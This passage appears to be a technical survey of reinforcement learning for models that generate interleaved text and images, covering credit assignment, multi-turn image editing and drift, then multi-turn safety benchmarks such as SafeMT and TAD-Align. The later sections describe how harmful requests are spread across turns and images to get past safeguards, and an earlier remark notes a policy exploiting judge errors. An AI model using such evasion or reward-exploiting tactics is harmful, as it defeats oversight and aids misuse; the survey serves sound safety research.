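$$\log \pi(\tau \mid c) = \sum_{k\,\in\,\mathrm{text}}\;\sum_{i} \log \pi(y_k^i \mid s_k, y_k^{<i}) \;+\; \sum_{k\,\in\,\mathrm{images}}\;\sum_{n} \log \pi(x_{n-1}^k \mid x_n^k, s_k)$$

An advantage computed for a large action applies to every small action within it, so one picture can receive more credit than another without a separate score for each denoising step.

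In practice, BRAID doesn't compute the second sum. It trains pictures with DiffusionNFT, a method that needs no step probabilities. The advantage first becomes a weight between 0 and 1, w = σ(A/ν), where σ is the logistic function and ν a temperature. For a finished picture x₀ mixed with noise z, the loss is

$$w\,\|v^{+} - (z - x_0)\|^2 + (1-w)\,\|v^{-} - (z - x_0)\|^2$$

with v⁺ = (1 − β)v_old + βv and v⁻ = (1 + β)v_old − βv. The first term pulls the new prediction v towards reproducing the picture, and the second pushes it away. At ν = 1, an advantage of +1 gives w = 0.73, so the pull wins. An advantage of −1 gives 0.27, and the push wins.

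Hu and colleagues call each chunk of text or picture a turn, but the user sends no messages in between. BRAID starts from BAGEL, generates at most three pictures per reply, and answers questions about spatial relations and fine visual detail. Its main reward is for a correct final answer, so it also counts as single-turn training without human preferences. Edit-R2, by contrast, trains over several real turns.

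Models that represent pictures as codes can avoid the problem of random steps. *Omni-R1* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains Anole, which predicts image codes just as it predicts words, so the token ratio covers both. Its tasks are again single questions with known answers.

### When one advantage covers the whole reply

In the first turn of the vase conversation, the user wants a picture of a blue vase and advice on flowers. The policy samples four replies, and the judge scores a reply 1 if both the picture and the advice are good, and 0 otherwise. The scores are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The last two columns of the table show the advantages if the judge had scored the text and the picture separately.

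| Reply | Advice | Picture | Score | Shared advantage | Text only | Picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Good | 1 | +1 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| B | Good | Vase is green | 0 | −1 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| C | Good | Good | 1 | +1 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| D | Poor | Good | 0 | −1 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

Under the shared advantage, every token of B's good advice and every denoising step of its green vase get −1. D's good picture also gets −1 because the advice next to it is poor.

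These errors partly cancel out. The good advice in A, B and C gets an average advantage of +0.33, while D's poor advice gets −1. Training therefore still moves in the right direction on average, but it needs more samples.

Sharing one reward can also be correct. If B's text had been a plan that called for a green vase, the text would have caused the bad picture and should share its low score. In CLEAR, a restored photo is useful only because of the answer that follows, so it should share that answer's reward. Separate scores make most sense when neither part depends much on the other, as with flower advice and a picture of an empty vase.

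### Separating the credit

The most direct remedy is to give each modality its own reward. *Efficient Reinforcement for Visual-Textual Thinking with Discrete Diffusion Model* (Kim, Takida and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that first draw on a problem image and then reason in words. Its method, LocFac-RL, rewards image tokens for similarity to a reference picture and text tokens for a correct, well-formatted answer. In the shared version, all tokens get the sum of both rewards.

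Both of LocFac-RL's base models, LaViDa-O and MMaDA-Parallel, use discrete diffusion, which fills in masked text and image tokens in parallel. During training, an image token could therefore depend on text that the model would normally write later. LocFac-RL also removes this dependence, so its gains may not come from the rewards alone. The method does not reward an image for making the answer easier to find, and most conversations have no reference image to compare with.

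BRAID keeps the shared reward and adds another for each intermediate picture. GPT-5.2 scores the picture from 1 to 10 on whether the visual operation was right, whether the picture is faithful to the original, whether it helps with the question, and whether it might mislead. The advantage for a picture is

$$A = A_{\mathrm{answer}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{vis}} \sum_{c=1}^{4} \frac{r_c - \mathrm{mean}(r_c)}{\mathrm{std}(r_c)}$$

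while text gets only A_answer. Each criterion is normalised separately because raw scores on different scales don't mix well. Suppose a correct reply has a picture that scores 5, and a wrong reply has one that scores 8. With 1 point for a correct answer, the raw totals are 6 and 8, and the wrong reply wins. After normalisation, both signals have the same spread, and λ_vis sets how much the picture counts. However, BRAID compares all pictures in a group even though they follow different texts. A picture drawn from a muddled plan can thus lose to one that had better instructions.

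Cheng and colleagues use a much simpler picture reward, which measures how smoothly the image codes change from one position to the next. It needs no judge, but a blank picture would get a perfect score. Omni-R1-Zero, the version trained without human-made examples of mixed reasoning, had an average accuracy of 15.9% with this reward, 13.0% without it, and 11.3% without any reinforcement learning. The test has 800 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about one point. Cheng and colleagues don't report training the text or the images alone.

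Even with separate rewards, comparing scores to a group average can give a bad picture a positive advantage if the others are worse. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *AlphaGRPO* when training BAGEL to find and fix mistakes in its own pictures. Suppose the first picture scores 0.6 and four attempts to fix it score 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. The average of the four attempts is 0.4, so training reinforces the second attempt even though it made the picture worse. Huang and colleagues give every attempt that fails to improve the picture the lowest score in the group. The scores become 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and only the first attempt gets a positive advantage. This raised the score on long prompts from TIIF-Bench, a test of following image instructions, from 77.8 to 79.5.

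*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) applies a similar rule to models that read images but don't generate them. The vision encoder gets its own advantage, based on whether the model perceived the image correctly, and the rest of the model gets the usual one. The method sets the encoder's advantage to zero if it is positive when the perception was wrong, or negative when the perception was right.

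### Joint training compared with training one part

The table compares training text alone, images alone, and both together. UniGRPO's figures are prompt-match scores from 0 to 100 on an internal test of 150 prompts, and the others are average accuracies in percent. "Separate" means images had their own reward.

| Method and base model | Before RL | Text only | Images only | Both, shared reward | Both, separate |
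|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGRPO, BAGEL | 77.7 | 80.8 | 82.1 | 83.8 | – |
| CLEAR, BAGEL | 63.0 | 63.5 | – | 65.0 | – |
| BRAID, BAGEL | 62.0 | 62.1 | – | 62.7 | 65.2 |
| LocFac-RL, LaViDa-O | 33.2 | 42.1 | 37.3 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| LocFac-RL, MMaDA-Parallel | 23.3 | 24.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 | 25.5 |

Joint training with a shared reward outperformed text-only training in all three BAGEL experiments but did worse on both discrete diffusion models. Joint training with separate image rewards performed best in every experiment that tested it.

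UniGRPO is the strongest evidence for a shared reward, since training text and image generation together beat training either one alone. Joint training also scored highest on GenEval, a public test of objects, counts and positions, with 0.90 against 0.88 for text only and 0.86 for images only. The plan and the picture serve the same goal there, so a shared reward should work well.

CLEAR's gain depends on how the picture gets back into the model. In the main version, the model reads the compressed picture directly. When it instead decoded the picture into pixels and encoded it again, joint training scored 63.7, only 0.2 points above text-only training. The pictures do carry useful information, since accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.1% when Hao and colleagues replaced the compressed picture with a compressed version of the damaged photo.

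In BRAID, adding image training with the shared reward gained 0.6 points, and adding the picture reward gained another 2.5. Image training with the shared reward alone helped on four of the seven benchmarks, made no difference on one and hurt on two. Hu and colleagues conclude that image training matters more than the picture reward, because removing image training lowers performance by 3.1 points and removing the picture reward lowers it by 2.5. But the picture reward acts only through image training, so the 3.1-point drop includes the loss of both.

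Most of the large gain from separate rewards on LaViDa-O comes from one of six benchmarks, CV-Bench, where accuracy rose from 44% to 64%. In these experiments, the single-part versions also generated only text or only images during training, so the update is not the only difference between them and the joint version.

### Which rewards reflect human preferences

Of the joint methods above, only UniGRPO's main experiment uses a reward model trained on human preferences. Huang and colleagues tested two such models, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, by training BAGEL with the same advantage for a written plan and the image that follows it. Training with either one raised BAGEL's score on short TIIF-Bench prompts but lowered its scores on the long ones and on GenEval.

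The team's own reward, DVReward, did better. A language model turns the request into yes-or-no questions about content and quality, such as whether steam is rising from a cup that should be hot. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model that the team didn't fine-tune on preferences, then answers the questions. Its confidence in "yes" becomes the score.

| Reward | Short prompts | Long prompts | GenEval |
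|---|---|---|---|
| None (BAGEL) | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| HPSv3 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 79.2 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| DVReward | 78.9 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

These benchmarks check whether pictures meet explicit requirements, which is also what DVReward measures. They say little about which pictures people would like better.

All of these experiments reward one part of the reply and use the other to help produce it. The text is a plan for the picture in UniGRPO and AlphaGRPO, while the picture is a step towards a written answer in CLEAR, BRAID, LocFac-RL and Omni-R1. A user who asks for a picture of a vase and advice on flowers wants both, and a judge may not be able to identify which part made the reply bad.

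A developer could find out whether the text or the picture caused a low score by sampling in a tree. The policy writes four texts and draws four pictures for each. Each picture's score is compared only with the scores of the other pictures for the same text, and each text's average score across its four pictures is compared with the averages for the other texts. If three of the four pictures for one text correctly show a blue vase and the fourth shows a green one, only the green one gets a negative advantage, and the text loses a quarter of its score instead of all of it. This takes 16 pictures per request, where ordinary sampling takes four. DualGRPO already samples in a tree, as Liu and colleagues note, but it trains a separate language model and image generator.

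## Training over several turns

The joint updates described above cover only one reply. Over several turns, each image the policy generates becomes part of the next prompt. Researchers must decide which turns deserve credit for a good session, and what to do with a rollout when an early image is bad. Most of the work so far covers image-editing sessions, in which the user writes text and the model replies with images.

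### A training round in Edit-R2

Ye and colleagues train BAGEL on about 10,000 three-turn sessions from the pipeline that produced MICE-Bench. Each session has a photo and three scripted messages, and the policy attempts it in six separate rollouts. Every turn of a rollout has four steps:

1. Restate the request. BAGEL's text side reads the whole history and rewrites the latest message, as in the untrained test on MICE-Bench. Under a standing rule that everything added must be blue, "add a cup" becomes "add a blue cup".
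2. Generate the picture. BAGEL's image side receives the history, with the rewritten message in place of the original, and refines noise into an edited picture in 15 steps.
3. Score the picture.
4. Stop or continue. If the score is below 0.5, the rollout ends. Otherwise the picture joins the history and the next scripted message follows.

The score is a weighted sum of the three MICE-Bench metrics:

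$$r_t = 0.33\,\mathrm{IF}_t + 0.33\,\mathrm{CC}_t + 0.33\,\mathrm{GA}_t$$

IF, CC and GA stand for instruction following, content consistency and global awareness.

After the rollouts, the method compares the scores at each turn, using only the rollouts that are still running:

$$A_t^{(i)} = \frac{r_t^{(i)} - \mathrm{mean}_{j \in \Omega_t}\, r_t^{(j)}}{\mathrm{std}_{j \in \Omega_t}\, r_t^{(j)}}$$

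Ω_t is the set of rollouts that scored at least 0.5 at every turn through turn t. The restated message and the picture share the advantage A_t, and one update changes both the text and image sides. The objective is UniGRPO's, averaged over turns.

Six rollouts of three turns, with 15 denoising steps per turn, take 270 steps per prompt if no rollout stops early. With guidance from both the text and the source image, each step takes about three runs of the network, so a prompt takes roughly 810. Scoring also takes a lot of computation. A vision-language model judges IF and GA four times each per picture, which can add up to 144 verdicts per prompt. Ye and colleagues reserved two GPUs on every machine for the judges.

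Each picture's score is the average of four sampled verdicts because single verdicts didn't work. In a test with IF as the only reward, training on one deterministic verdict per picture made the policy steadily worse at turn one, while training on the average of four made it steadily better. Repeated voting barely raised judges' accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, so the benefit here probably comes from finer scores. For example, a doubtful edit that splits the verdicts two to two gets 0.5 instead of 0 or 1.

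### Why failed rollouts stop

A judge can mistakenly give a ruined picture a high score, which distorts the advantages of the other rollouts in the group. Suppose four good rollouts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 at turn three. Their mean is 0.75, so the 0.8 rollout has an advantage of about +0.45. If two more rollouts went wrong at turn two but the judge gives their garbled turn-three pictures 1.0, the mean of all six rises to 0.83. The 0.8 rollout's advantage drops to −0.22 and the two garbled ones get +1.12, the highest in the group, so training would discourage a good edit and reinforce the garbled ones.

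Stopping the two rollouts at turn two prevents this if the judge detects the first failure. The threshold is fairly lenient. With a consistency of 0.85, an edit that follows the latest message but breaks the standing rule scores 0.61, and the rollout continues. An edit with the same consistency that fails both tests scores 0.28, and the rollout stops.

The published algorithm stops a rollout before the failed turn enters the training data, so the worst edits never receive a negative advantage. Training discourages them only indirectly, by reinforcing the best of the remaining edits. If only one edit remains, it provides no training signal because there is nothing to compare it with.

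Edit-R2 has two further weaknesses. First, GRPO's group average is a fair baseline when all replies follow the same history, but at turn two each rollout has its own first picture. A rollout with a slightly damaged first picture loses consistency points at turn two even if its second edit is flawless. Second, Ye and colleagues define the goal as the total reward over the session, but the advantage at each turn contains only that turn's reward, so a first edit gets no credit for making the third one easier. In terms of the REFUEL experiment, Edit-R2 trains on the model's own history but optimises only the current reply.

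### Gains and ablation

The table shows results on MICE-Bench at turns one, two and three, with one component added per row. The average covers all three metrics.

| Version | Average | Instruction following | Content consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 61.7 / 55.7 / 57.9 | 51.4 / 42.1 / 50.2 | 89.1 / 85.3 / 79.9 |
| Image training only (Flow-GRPO) | 64.1 / 59.4 / 59.8 | 54.0 / 49.3 / 55.2 | 88.3 / 82.5 / 72.3 |
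| + restated requests | 62.9 / 62.5 / 63.8 | 52.7 / 51.5 / 56.5 | 88.9 / 84.7 / 79.0 |
| + training of the restatements | 64.6 / 64.4 / 64.7 | 54.5 / 55.3 / 58.1 | 88.8 / 84.4 / 78.0 |
| + stopping failed rollouts (Edit-R2) | 64.7 / 67.8 / 65.4 | 54.8 / 60.8 / 58.6 | 88.6 / 84.3 / 78.5 |

Edit-R2 scores about 3 points higher than BAGEL in instruction following at turn one, 19 at turn two and 8 at turn three. Its global awareness score is 19 points higher at turn two and 15 at turn three. Its average at turn three is also higher than GPT-Image-1's 58.5, but GPT-Image-1 follows more of the instructions, 62.1% against 58.6%.

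Flow-GRPO alone improves on BAGEL's average score by 2.4, 3.7 and 1.9 points at turns one, two and three, according to the table in Ye and colleagues' paper. The largest gain is therefore at turn two, although they write that the method helps mainly at turn one. Instruction following improves by 2.6, 7.2 and 5.0 points, but content consistency falls by 7.6 points at turn three, which holds back the average there. The model has learned to carry out more edits, but it also damages more of the photo.

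Restating the requests repairs most of that damage. It adds 6.7 points of consistency at turn three but only 1.3 points of instruction following. A message that names the object and its place may help the generator keep the rest of the image unchanged. After training, for example, the text side added "in the circular planter" to "the tree". Before training, it often rambled until it reached the length limit, without finishing the rewritten request.

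Stopping failed rollouts raises instruction following by 5.5 points at turn two but only about half a point at turn three. The smaller gain at turn three is odd for a method meant to stop errors from building up.

These gains probably overstate the improvement because the rewards are also the test metrics, and the training and test sessions come from the same pipeline. The judges also belong to the same model family, with Qwen3-VL-32B scoring the images in training and the larger Qwen3-VL-235B scoring them in the test. On 400 edits that people had checked for global awareness, the smaller judge agreed with the human judgments 68.3% of the time and the larger one 81.5%. The smaller judge tended to pass edits that broke a standing rule. If both judges make the same kind of mistake, the policy can learn to exploit it in training and raise its test score by doing so.

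On EdiVal-Bench, the share of sessions with three successful edits rose by about 2 points, which is only 12 more sessions out of 572. Consistency fell by almost a point, so the combined average rose by only 0.6. Restating rules and pronouns can't help much in sessions that contain neither, and the small gain suggests that Edit-R2 does little against contamination.

### One score for the whole session

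*MT-EditFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives every turn credit for the outcome of the whole session. It trains two dedicated image editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein, on 2,319 photos with three edits each. The editor receives only the latest picture and the current message, so this training can address contamination but not dilution.

Qwen3-VL-8B views all three edits in a rollout and writes out its reasoning before scoring each edit from 1 to 5. The average score is the instruction-following reward. Huang and colleagues also tried a stricter reward that is 1 if all three edits succeed and 0 otherwise. This is closer to what a user wants, but it made the model worse. If each edit in a hard session has a 20% chance of success, all three succeed in only 0.8% of rollouts. About 88% of groups of 16 rollouts would then contain no successes and provide no training signal.

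The consistency reward gets its own advantage, and the method adds the two:

$$A = A_{\mathrm{IF}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{CC}}\, A_{\mathrm{CC}}$$

Adding the raw rewards would give consistency almost no influence, since the variance of the instruction-following scores within a group was 5.8 times that of the consistency scores. Edit-R2 does add raw scores, so consistency probably has less influence there than its one-third weight suggests. But when the consistency weight λ_CC was set as high as 1, FLUX.1 learned to make tiny changes or none, and its instruction following fell from 56.1% to 50.4% while its consistency rose only slightly. A weight of 0.3 gave the best balance on FLUX.2.

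Every denoising step of every turn then receives A. The rewards and the way they reach the model differ from Edit-R2's in several respects:

| | Edit-R2 | MT-EditFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Pass or fail, averaged over four verdicts | 1 to 5, after written reasoning |
| Standing rules and pronouns | Separate reward | No reward |
| Combining rewards | Adds the scores | Normalises each, then adds |
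| Credit | Each turn gets the advantage from its own score | Every turn gets the session's advantage |
| After a failed edit | The rollout stops | The rollout continues |

Giving every edit in a session the same advantage lets a careful first edit benefit from the later edits it makes possible, but it doesn't distinguish good edits from bad ones within the session. Suppose the three edits in one rollout score 5, 1 and 5, and those in another score 4, 3 and 3. The averages are 3.7 and 3.3, so the first rollout's failed second edit gets a higher advantage than the second rollout's mediocre one.

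Huang and colleagues describe the consistency reward in two conflicting ways. In the main text, they compare the last picture with the original photo and warn against comparing neighboring pictures, because the earlier one may already have drifted. In the appendix, they say the reward actually compares neighboring pictures. If the appendix is right, the reward favors preserving damage from the previous turn.

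On EdiVal-Bench, with photos the models hadn't seen in training, FLUX.1 Kontext's share of sessions with three successful edits rose from 16.6% to 22.9% after training. Before training, its success rate per turn fell from 60.0% at turn one to 51.4% at turn three. Afterwards, it fell only from 62.2% to 61.2%, so the model had become much better at editing its own images. FLUX.2 Klein already lost little between turns, and its share of sessions with three successful edits rose less, from 28.7% to 31.5%. The benchmark's combined score at turn three, which includes consistency, rose by 6.9 points for FLUX.1 and 2.9 for FLUX.2.

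BAGEL and FLUX.1 Kontext start with almost the same score on EdiVal-Bench, and MT-EditFlow's gain of 6.3 points is three times Edit-R2's. But MT-EditFlow trained on sessions like those in EdiVal-Bench, while Edit-R2 trained on sessions with standing rules and pronouns. Each method gains most on the kind of session it was trained on. Even training FLUX on single edits raised its turn-three score considerably, though training on all three turns raised it further.

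The main results use DiffusionNFT, the method that BRAID uses for its pictures. DiffusionNFT reached a combined score of 45.6 with FLUX.1, compared with 44.0 for Flow-GRPO. It also took 21 hours to reach about 700 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took 34.

### Drift as a fault that distillation can fix

If a model's later pictures get worse only because it was never trained on its own output, it needs good examples more than a reward. *MT Forcing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides those examples by distillation, training a student model to match a teacher.

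The teacher makes all the edits so far in one go. If the user has asked for a vase and then asked to make it blue, the teacher receives the original photo and the request "add a blue vase". Its picture has been through only one edit, so errors have had no chance to build up. The student works turn by turn from its own pictures. Training pulls the student's pictures at each turn towards the teacher's:

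$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i \,\|\, q_i\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Here p_i is the distribution of the student's pictures at turn i of N, and q_i is the distribution of the teacher's pictures for the combined request. The method adds noise to both distributions, then compares them.

The first term can't ensure that the pictures in a session match one another. When the teacher generated a teapot in several separate edits, its floral pattern changed each time. A student that ignored its earlier pictures and generated a new teapot every turn would match the teacher perfectly. The second term, an ordinary flow-matching loss on sessions with consistent reference pictures, trains the student to continue from the picture it already has. If λ is too large, the pictures become blurry.

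Found in Conversation paired a teacher and student in a similar way for text. Zhao and colleagues also use distillation to counter drift. According to Chen and colleagues, Zhao's method degrades an image through repeated edits meant to leave it unchanged, then trains the student on the degraded image to match what a teacher predicts from the clean one.

MT Forcing raised the unified model SenseNova-U1.5's instruction-following score at turn eight from 4.52 to 9.17 out of 10 on the 100 eight-turn sessions in MTEdit-Bench that need no memory. Image quality stayed between 4.20 and 4.35 out of 5 over the eight turns, whereas it had fallen from 4.09 to 3.03 without MT Forcing. But consistency at turn one dropped slightly, from 9.49 to 8.82.

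Averaged over all eight turns, both parts of the method are necessary:

| Training | Instruction following | Consistency | Image quality | Shift between pictures (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.47 | 7.09 | 3.83 | 6.34 |
| Teacher's combined edits only | 9.02 | 7.64 | 4.12 | 2.51 |
| Reference sessions only | 9.10 | 7.83 | 3.92 | 2.74 |
| Both | 9.66 | 8.40 | 4.30 | 0.74 |

The last column shows how far matching points move between one picture and the next. Training on the reference sessions alone did little to improve image quality, which fits the idea that clean histories can't prepare a model for histories that contain its own mistakes.

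This is stronger evidence about drift than either reinforcement learning method offers, because the sessions are longer and there was no reward model for the student to exploit. But the same team built the benchmark, and none of these sessions has a standing rule or a pronoun. Distillation also can't teach the student to prefer one correct picture to another unless the teacher already does. It would be natural to remove drift by distillation first, then use preferences for the remaining choices.

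### Choosing which pictures the generator uses

Giving the image generator fewer earlier images can also limit both dilution and contamination. *Scaling Unified Multimodal Models to Long-Horizon Interleaved Generation* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this for illustrated stories with dozens of images.

The model first draws a reference picture of each recurring character and keeps it available throughout. Before each new image, the model predicts which scene comes next. The generator then attends to the reference pictures, the most recent images, and the first and latest images from that scene. The part of the model that reads and plans can still reason about the rest of the history, which is kept in condensed form.

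In a test with 24 images per story, GPT-6 rated scene consistency at 3.26 out of 5. The rating fell to 2.85 when the generator used only the last four images. For scenes that return after at least eight images, leaving out the character references lowered the rating from 3.10 to 2.03.

Peng and colleagues also trained the model on histories that contain some of its own images, with the correct next image as the target. Compared with the same amount of training on perfect histories, this raised the rating for character identity from 3.23 to 3.59 and for scenes from 2.71 to 3.25. The result agrees with that of MT Forcing, which also uses no reward.

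All the images in a story answer one request, so no user objects to an image along the way. In a conversation, the same selection could help when someone asks to go back to the vase from six turns ago. But the model would have to work out which picture the user means, and scene labels may not be enough to identify it when every picture shows the same table.

### Planning around the generator

*InterleaveThinker* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) leaves the image generator unchanged and trains two helpers based on Qwen3-VL-8B. A planner writes the text and drawing instructions for every step in advance. A critic then checks each picture and, if the picture fails, rewrites the instruction for another attempt.

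One answer can require more than 25 calls to the generator, so Zheng and colleagues considered reinforcement learning on the whole sequence too expensive. They train the critic with GRPO on one attempt at a time:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\mathrm{format}} + 0.5\,\big(0.2\,R_{\mathrm{accuracy}} + 0.8\,R_{\mathrm{improvement}}\big)$$

The accuracy reward depends on whether the critic correctly passes or fails the picture. The improvement reward is the change in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after the rewrite. Zheng and colleagues argue that if every step succeeds, the whole answer will too.

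With the generator FLUX.2 Klein, the system scored 66.3 on UEval, a test of answers that combine text and images, close to Nano Banana's 66.0. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The system scored 48.1 with untrained helpers, fine-tuning the planner raised this to 60.5, and fine-tuning the critic raised it to 64.5. Reinforcement learning with GRPO added the last 1.8 points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the helpers and no training, the system scored 77.4.

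*GMO-E²DIT* (2026), an editing agent for product photos, trains over several rounds with a frozen editor. A stronger vision-language model checks the picture after each round, and each round's reward applies only to the text the agent wrote in that round. A poor correction therefore doesn't count against a good initial plan. This avoids the unclear credit assignment in MT-EditFlow.

UniWeaver uses planning to improve a model's output, even without training. Chen, Zhong and colleagues have a unified model divide a request into parts, write the text and image instructions for each part, and choose a shared visual style. The model then checks each image against a short list and can redraw it up to twice. On the team's benchmark, this raised BAGEL's score from 27.7 to 58.9. Fine-tuning BAGEL on 10,000 plans written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised it to 87.1.

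That fine-tuning did not change the image generator's weights, yet the score for showing the right content in the images rose from 64.8 to 91.4. Evidently, BAGEL could draw much of what had been missing once it had better instructions. The gain would probably be smaller on other kinds of tasks, because the test tasks come from the same 20 families as the training tasks.

In a conversation, neither InterleaveThinker nor UniWeaver could plan all the steps in advance, because the user chooses the next message after seeing the last picture. Even if every step succeeds, the plan is no longer useful if the user dislikes the result. The critic is easier to reuse, since it can check a picture before the user sees it. A developer should try a prompted critic before starting multi-turn reinforcement learning, because it needs no training and shows how many failures come from poor instructions.

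### How far the rewards stand for human preferences

None of these methods trains on people's choices. Edit-R2 and MT-EditFlow reward edits that follow instructions and preserve the photo, as judged by general models and image-comparison tools. MT Forcing and the visual-memory method use no reward, and InterleaveThinker relies on Gemini's scores. Ye and colleagues' check of 400 edits measures agreement about whether an edit obeyed a rule, not whether anyone liked it.

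These rewards cover part of what people prefer, since people want their instructions followed. In the vase conversation, the rewards would penalize a model for moving the vase back to the middle of the table. They would not help it choose between two sets of stripes that both match the jug, or decide whether advice on flowers needs a picture. Huang and colleagues deliberately leave out visual quality because editors that pursue it often drift from the original photo, but InterMT's labelers scored it in every turn.

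The training sessions also limit what a policy can learn. Edit-R2 and MT-EditFlow both train with scripted users, so a policy could never benefit from asking a question.

As of December 2026, no published policy appears to have been trained on human preferences over whole interleaved conversations. *InterMT* supplies the preference labels for training one. A developer could start with MT-EditFlow's update and replace its reward with a conversation-level judge's score. A simulated user would have to reply to each picture, and the update would also have to cover text, as Edit-R2's does. Each opening request would take 1,200 denoising steps (16 rollouts of five turns, with one picture per turn and 15 steps per picture), more than four times as many as in Edit-R2.

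## Training and testing for harm across turns and images

None of InterMT's nine rating dimensions covers harm. A judge trained only on its helpfulness labels could reward a model for completing a dangerous request, so a developer has to train and test for safety separately.

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a house and asks about its architectural style. In the second turn, they mention that a former partner has moved there and cut off contact. In the third, they ask which neighborhood the house is in. The photo and the last question are each harmless alone, but an answer could help the user find someone who is hiding from them. If the user instead says in the second turn that their grandmother once lived there, the model should answer. A safety check that reads one message or image at a time can't distinguish these conversations. A turn-level label on the first reply can't either, because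 describing the house is a good reply in both.

In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a conversation can hide harm. The user may conceal the goal at first, the risk may build up over several replies, and text and images may be dangerous only in combination. To measure the effect of images, the team removed them from 756 unsafe conversations, turn by turn, and had the models reply again. The number of turns with a risk score of 4 or 5 out of 5 fell from 652 to 411. This probably overstates the effect, because the team had selected conversations that turned out unsafe with the images, and some replies would have been safer on a second try even with the images.

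### SafeMT

*SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models still refuse a harmful request when it comes at the end of a conversation. The dataset has 2,000 harmful requests across 17 scenarios. Each request is paired with an image and expanded into conversations of two, four, six and eight turns. GPT-4o-mini labeled the replies of 17 models as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched human ones 89% of the time. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies, with averages calculated from the published figures.

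| Model | Single prompt | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 19.0 | 33.2 | 43.7 | 44.7 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 35.8 | 46.8 | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 32.2 | 33.9 | 36.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 10.7 | 19.1 | 30.2 | 35.3 | 42.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 41.4 | 42.4 | 54.1 | 51.5 | 54.2 |

All 17 models gave more unsafe replies after eight turns than after a single prompt, and about four-fifths of the average increase came by turn four. Zhu, Dai and colleagues suggest three reasons. Safety training may lose influence as the conversation grows, much as early instructions do in context dilution. A harmful request may be split across turns into pieces that each look harmless. A model that has complied for several turns may also keep complying.

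However, the conversations differ from the single prompts in more than the number of turns. They also use known techniques for evading safeguards, which may account for some of the increase. Other models wrote the earlier replies, and the team edited refusals out of them, so the tested model continues a cooperative history that it might never have produced itself. In medical, legal and financial scenarios, a reply also counts as unsafe if it lacks a warning that it isn't professional advice, which is a much smaller fault than helping with a crime.

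The team combines the results into a Safety Index:

$$\mathrm{SI} = \left(1 - \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{ASR}_k\right)\big(1 - \mathrm{mean}(\sigma)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-k}}{\sum_j e^{-j}}$$

ASR_k is the attack success rate, the share of unsafe replies in conversations of k turns. For each request, σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), counted from the shortest conversation in which the attack worked. The first factor penalizes early failures, and the second penalizes inconsistency.

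If k is the number of turns, the first factor gives the single prompt 70% of the weight and the eight-turn conversation less than 0.1%, so the index hardly measures long conversations. The second factor can give a better score to a model that fails more often. For one request, a model that is unsafe only at two turns gets an index of 0.42, while a model that is unsafe at two, four, six and eight turns gets 0.70 because its failures are consistent. Developers should report the success rate at each length instead of the index.

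### TAD-Align

*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models on conversations with harmful goals. Its dataset, MINT-Safe, has 11,270 conversations, which average four turns and about 1.5 images each. One model plans the attack, a second writes the user's messages and can request generated images, and a third replies. The team keeps a conversation only if several judge models all approve it. The method needs no human preference labels.

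Training has two stages. The first fine-tunes the model on 500 single-turn examples, of which 300 are refusals of harmful requests and 200 are medical or financial questions. The second uses GRPO. The model generates eight rollouts for a conversation, and InternVL3-78B scores each turn's helpfulness h_t and safety s_t. The reward for a rollout is

$$R = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(0.1\,h_t + s_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{U_t}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}, \qquad U_t = V_t\,e^{-\bar{s}_t}$$

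where V_t is the variance of the eight safety scores at turn t and s̄_t is their mean. A turn counts for more when some rollouts are safe and others aren't, since this suggests that the model hasn't settled on how to behave.

Suppose all eight rollouts of the house conversation are safe in the first two turns, but four name the neighborhood in the third. If safe replies score 1 and unsafe ones 0, the third turn has a variance of 0.25 and a mean of 0.5, so U is 0.15. That turn's weight is 37%, compared with 32% for each of the others. On this scale, one turn can count at most about 17% more than another, but with scores from 0 to 10, the same formula can make one turn count over 20 times as much as another.

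If all eight replies are equally unsafe, the variance is zero and the turn gets no extra weight. The exponential term, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues say handles this case, has no effect because it is multiplied by zero. Even with extra weight, GRPO couldn't learn from such a turn, because there is no safer reply to reinforce. The first stage helps by teaching the model to refuse at least some of the time. Without it, the model often answered even when it had recognized the harmful intent, and reinforcement learning brought only modest gains.

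TAD-Align lowered the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on eight-turn SafeMT conversations from 48.9% to 28.1%. MM-DPO, a single-turn method, lowered the rate from 44.3% to 33.8% on the single prompts of JailbreakV but only from 48.9% to 44.8% on SafeMT. Another single-turn method, SPA-VL, reached 30.9% on SafeMT, but GPT-4o rated its replies more helpful than the original model's in only 33% of decided comparisons, against 63% for TAD-Align. SafeMT isn't a fully independent test of TAD-Align, since the two projects share several researchers and take requests from some of the same datasets.

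### SaFeR-Steer

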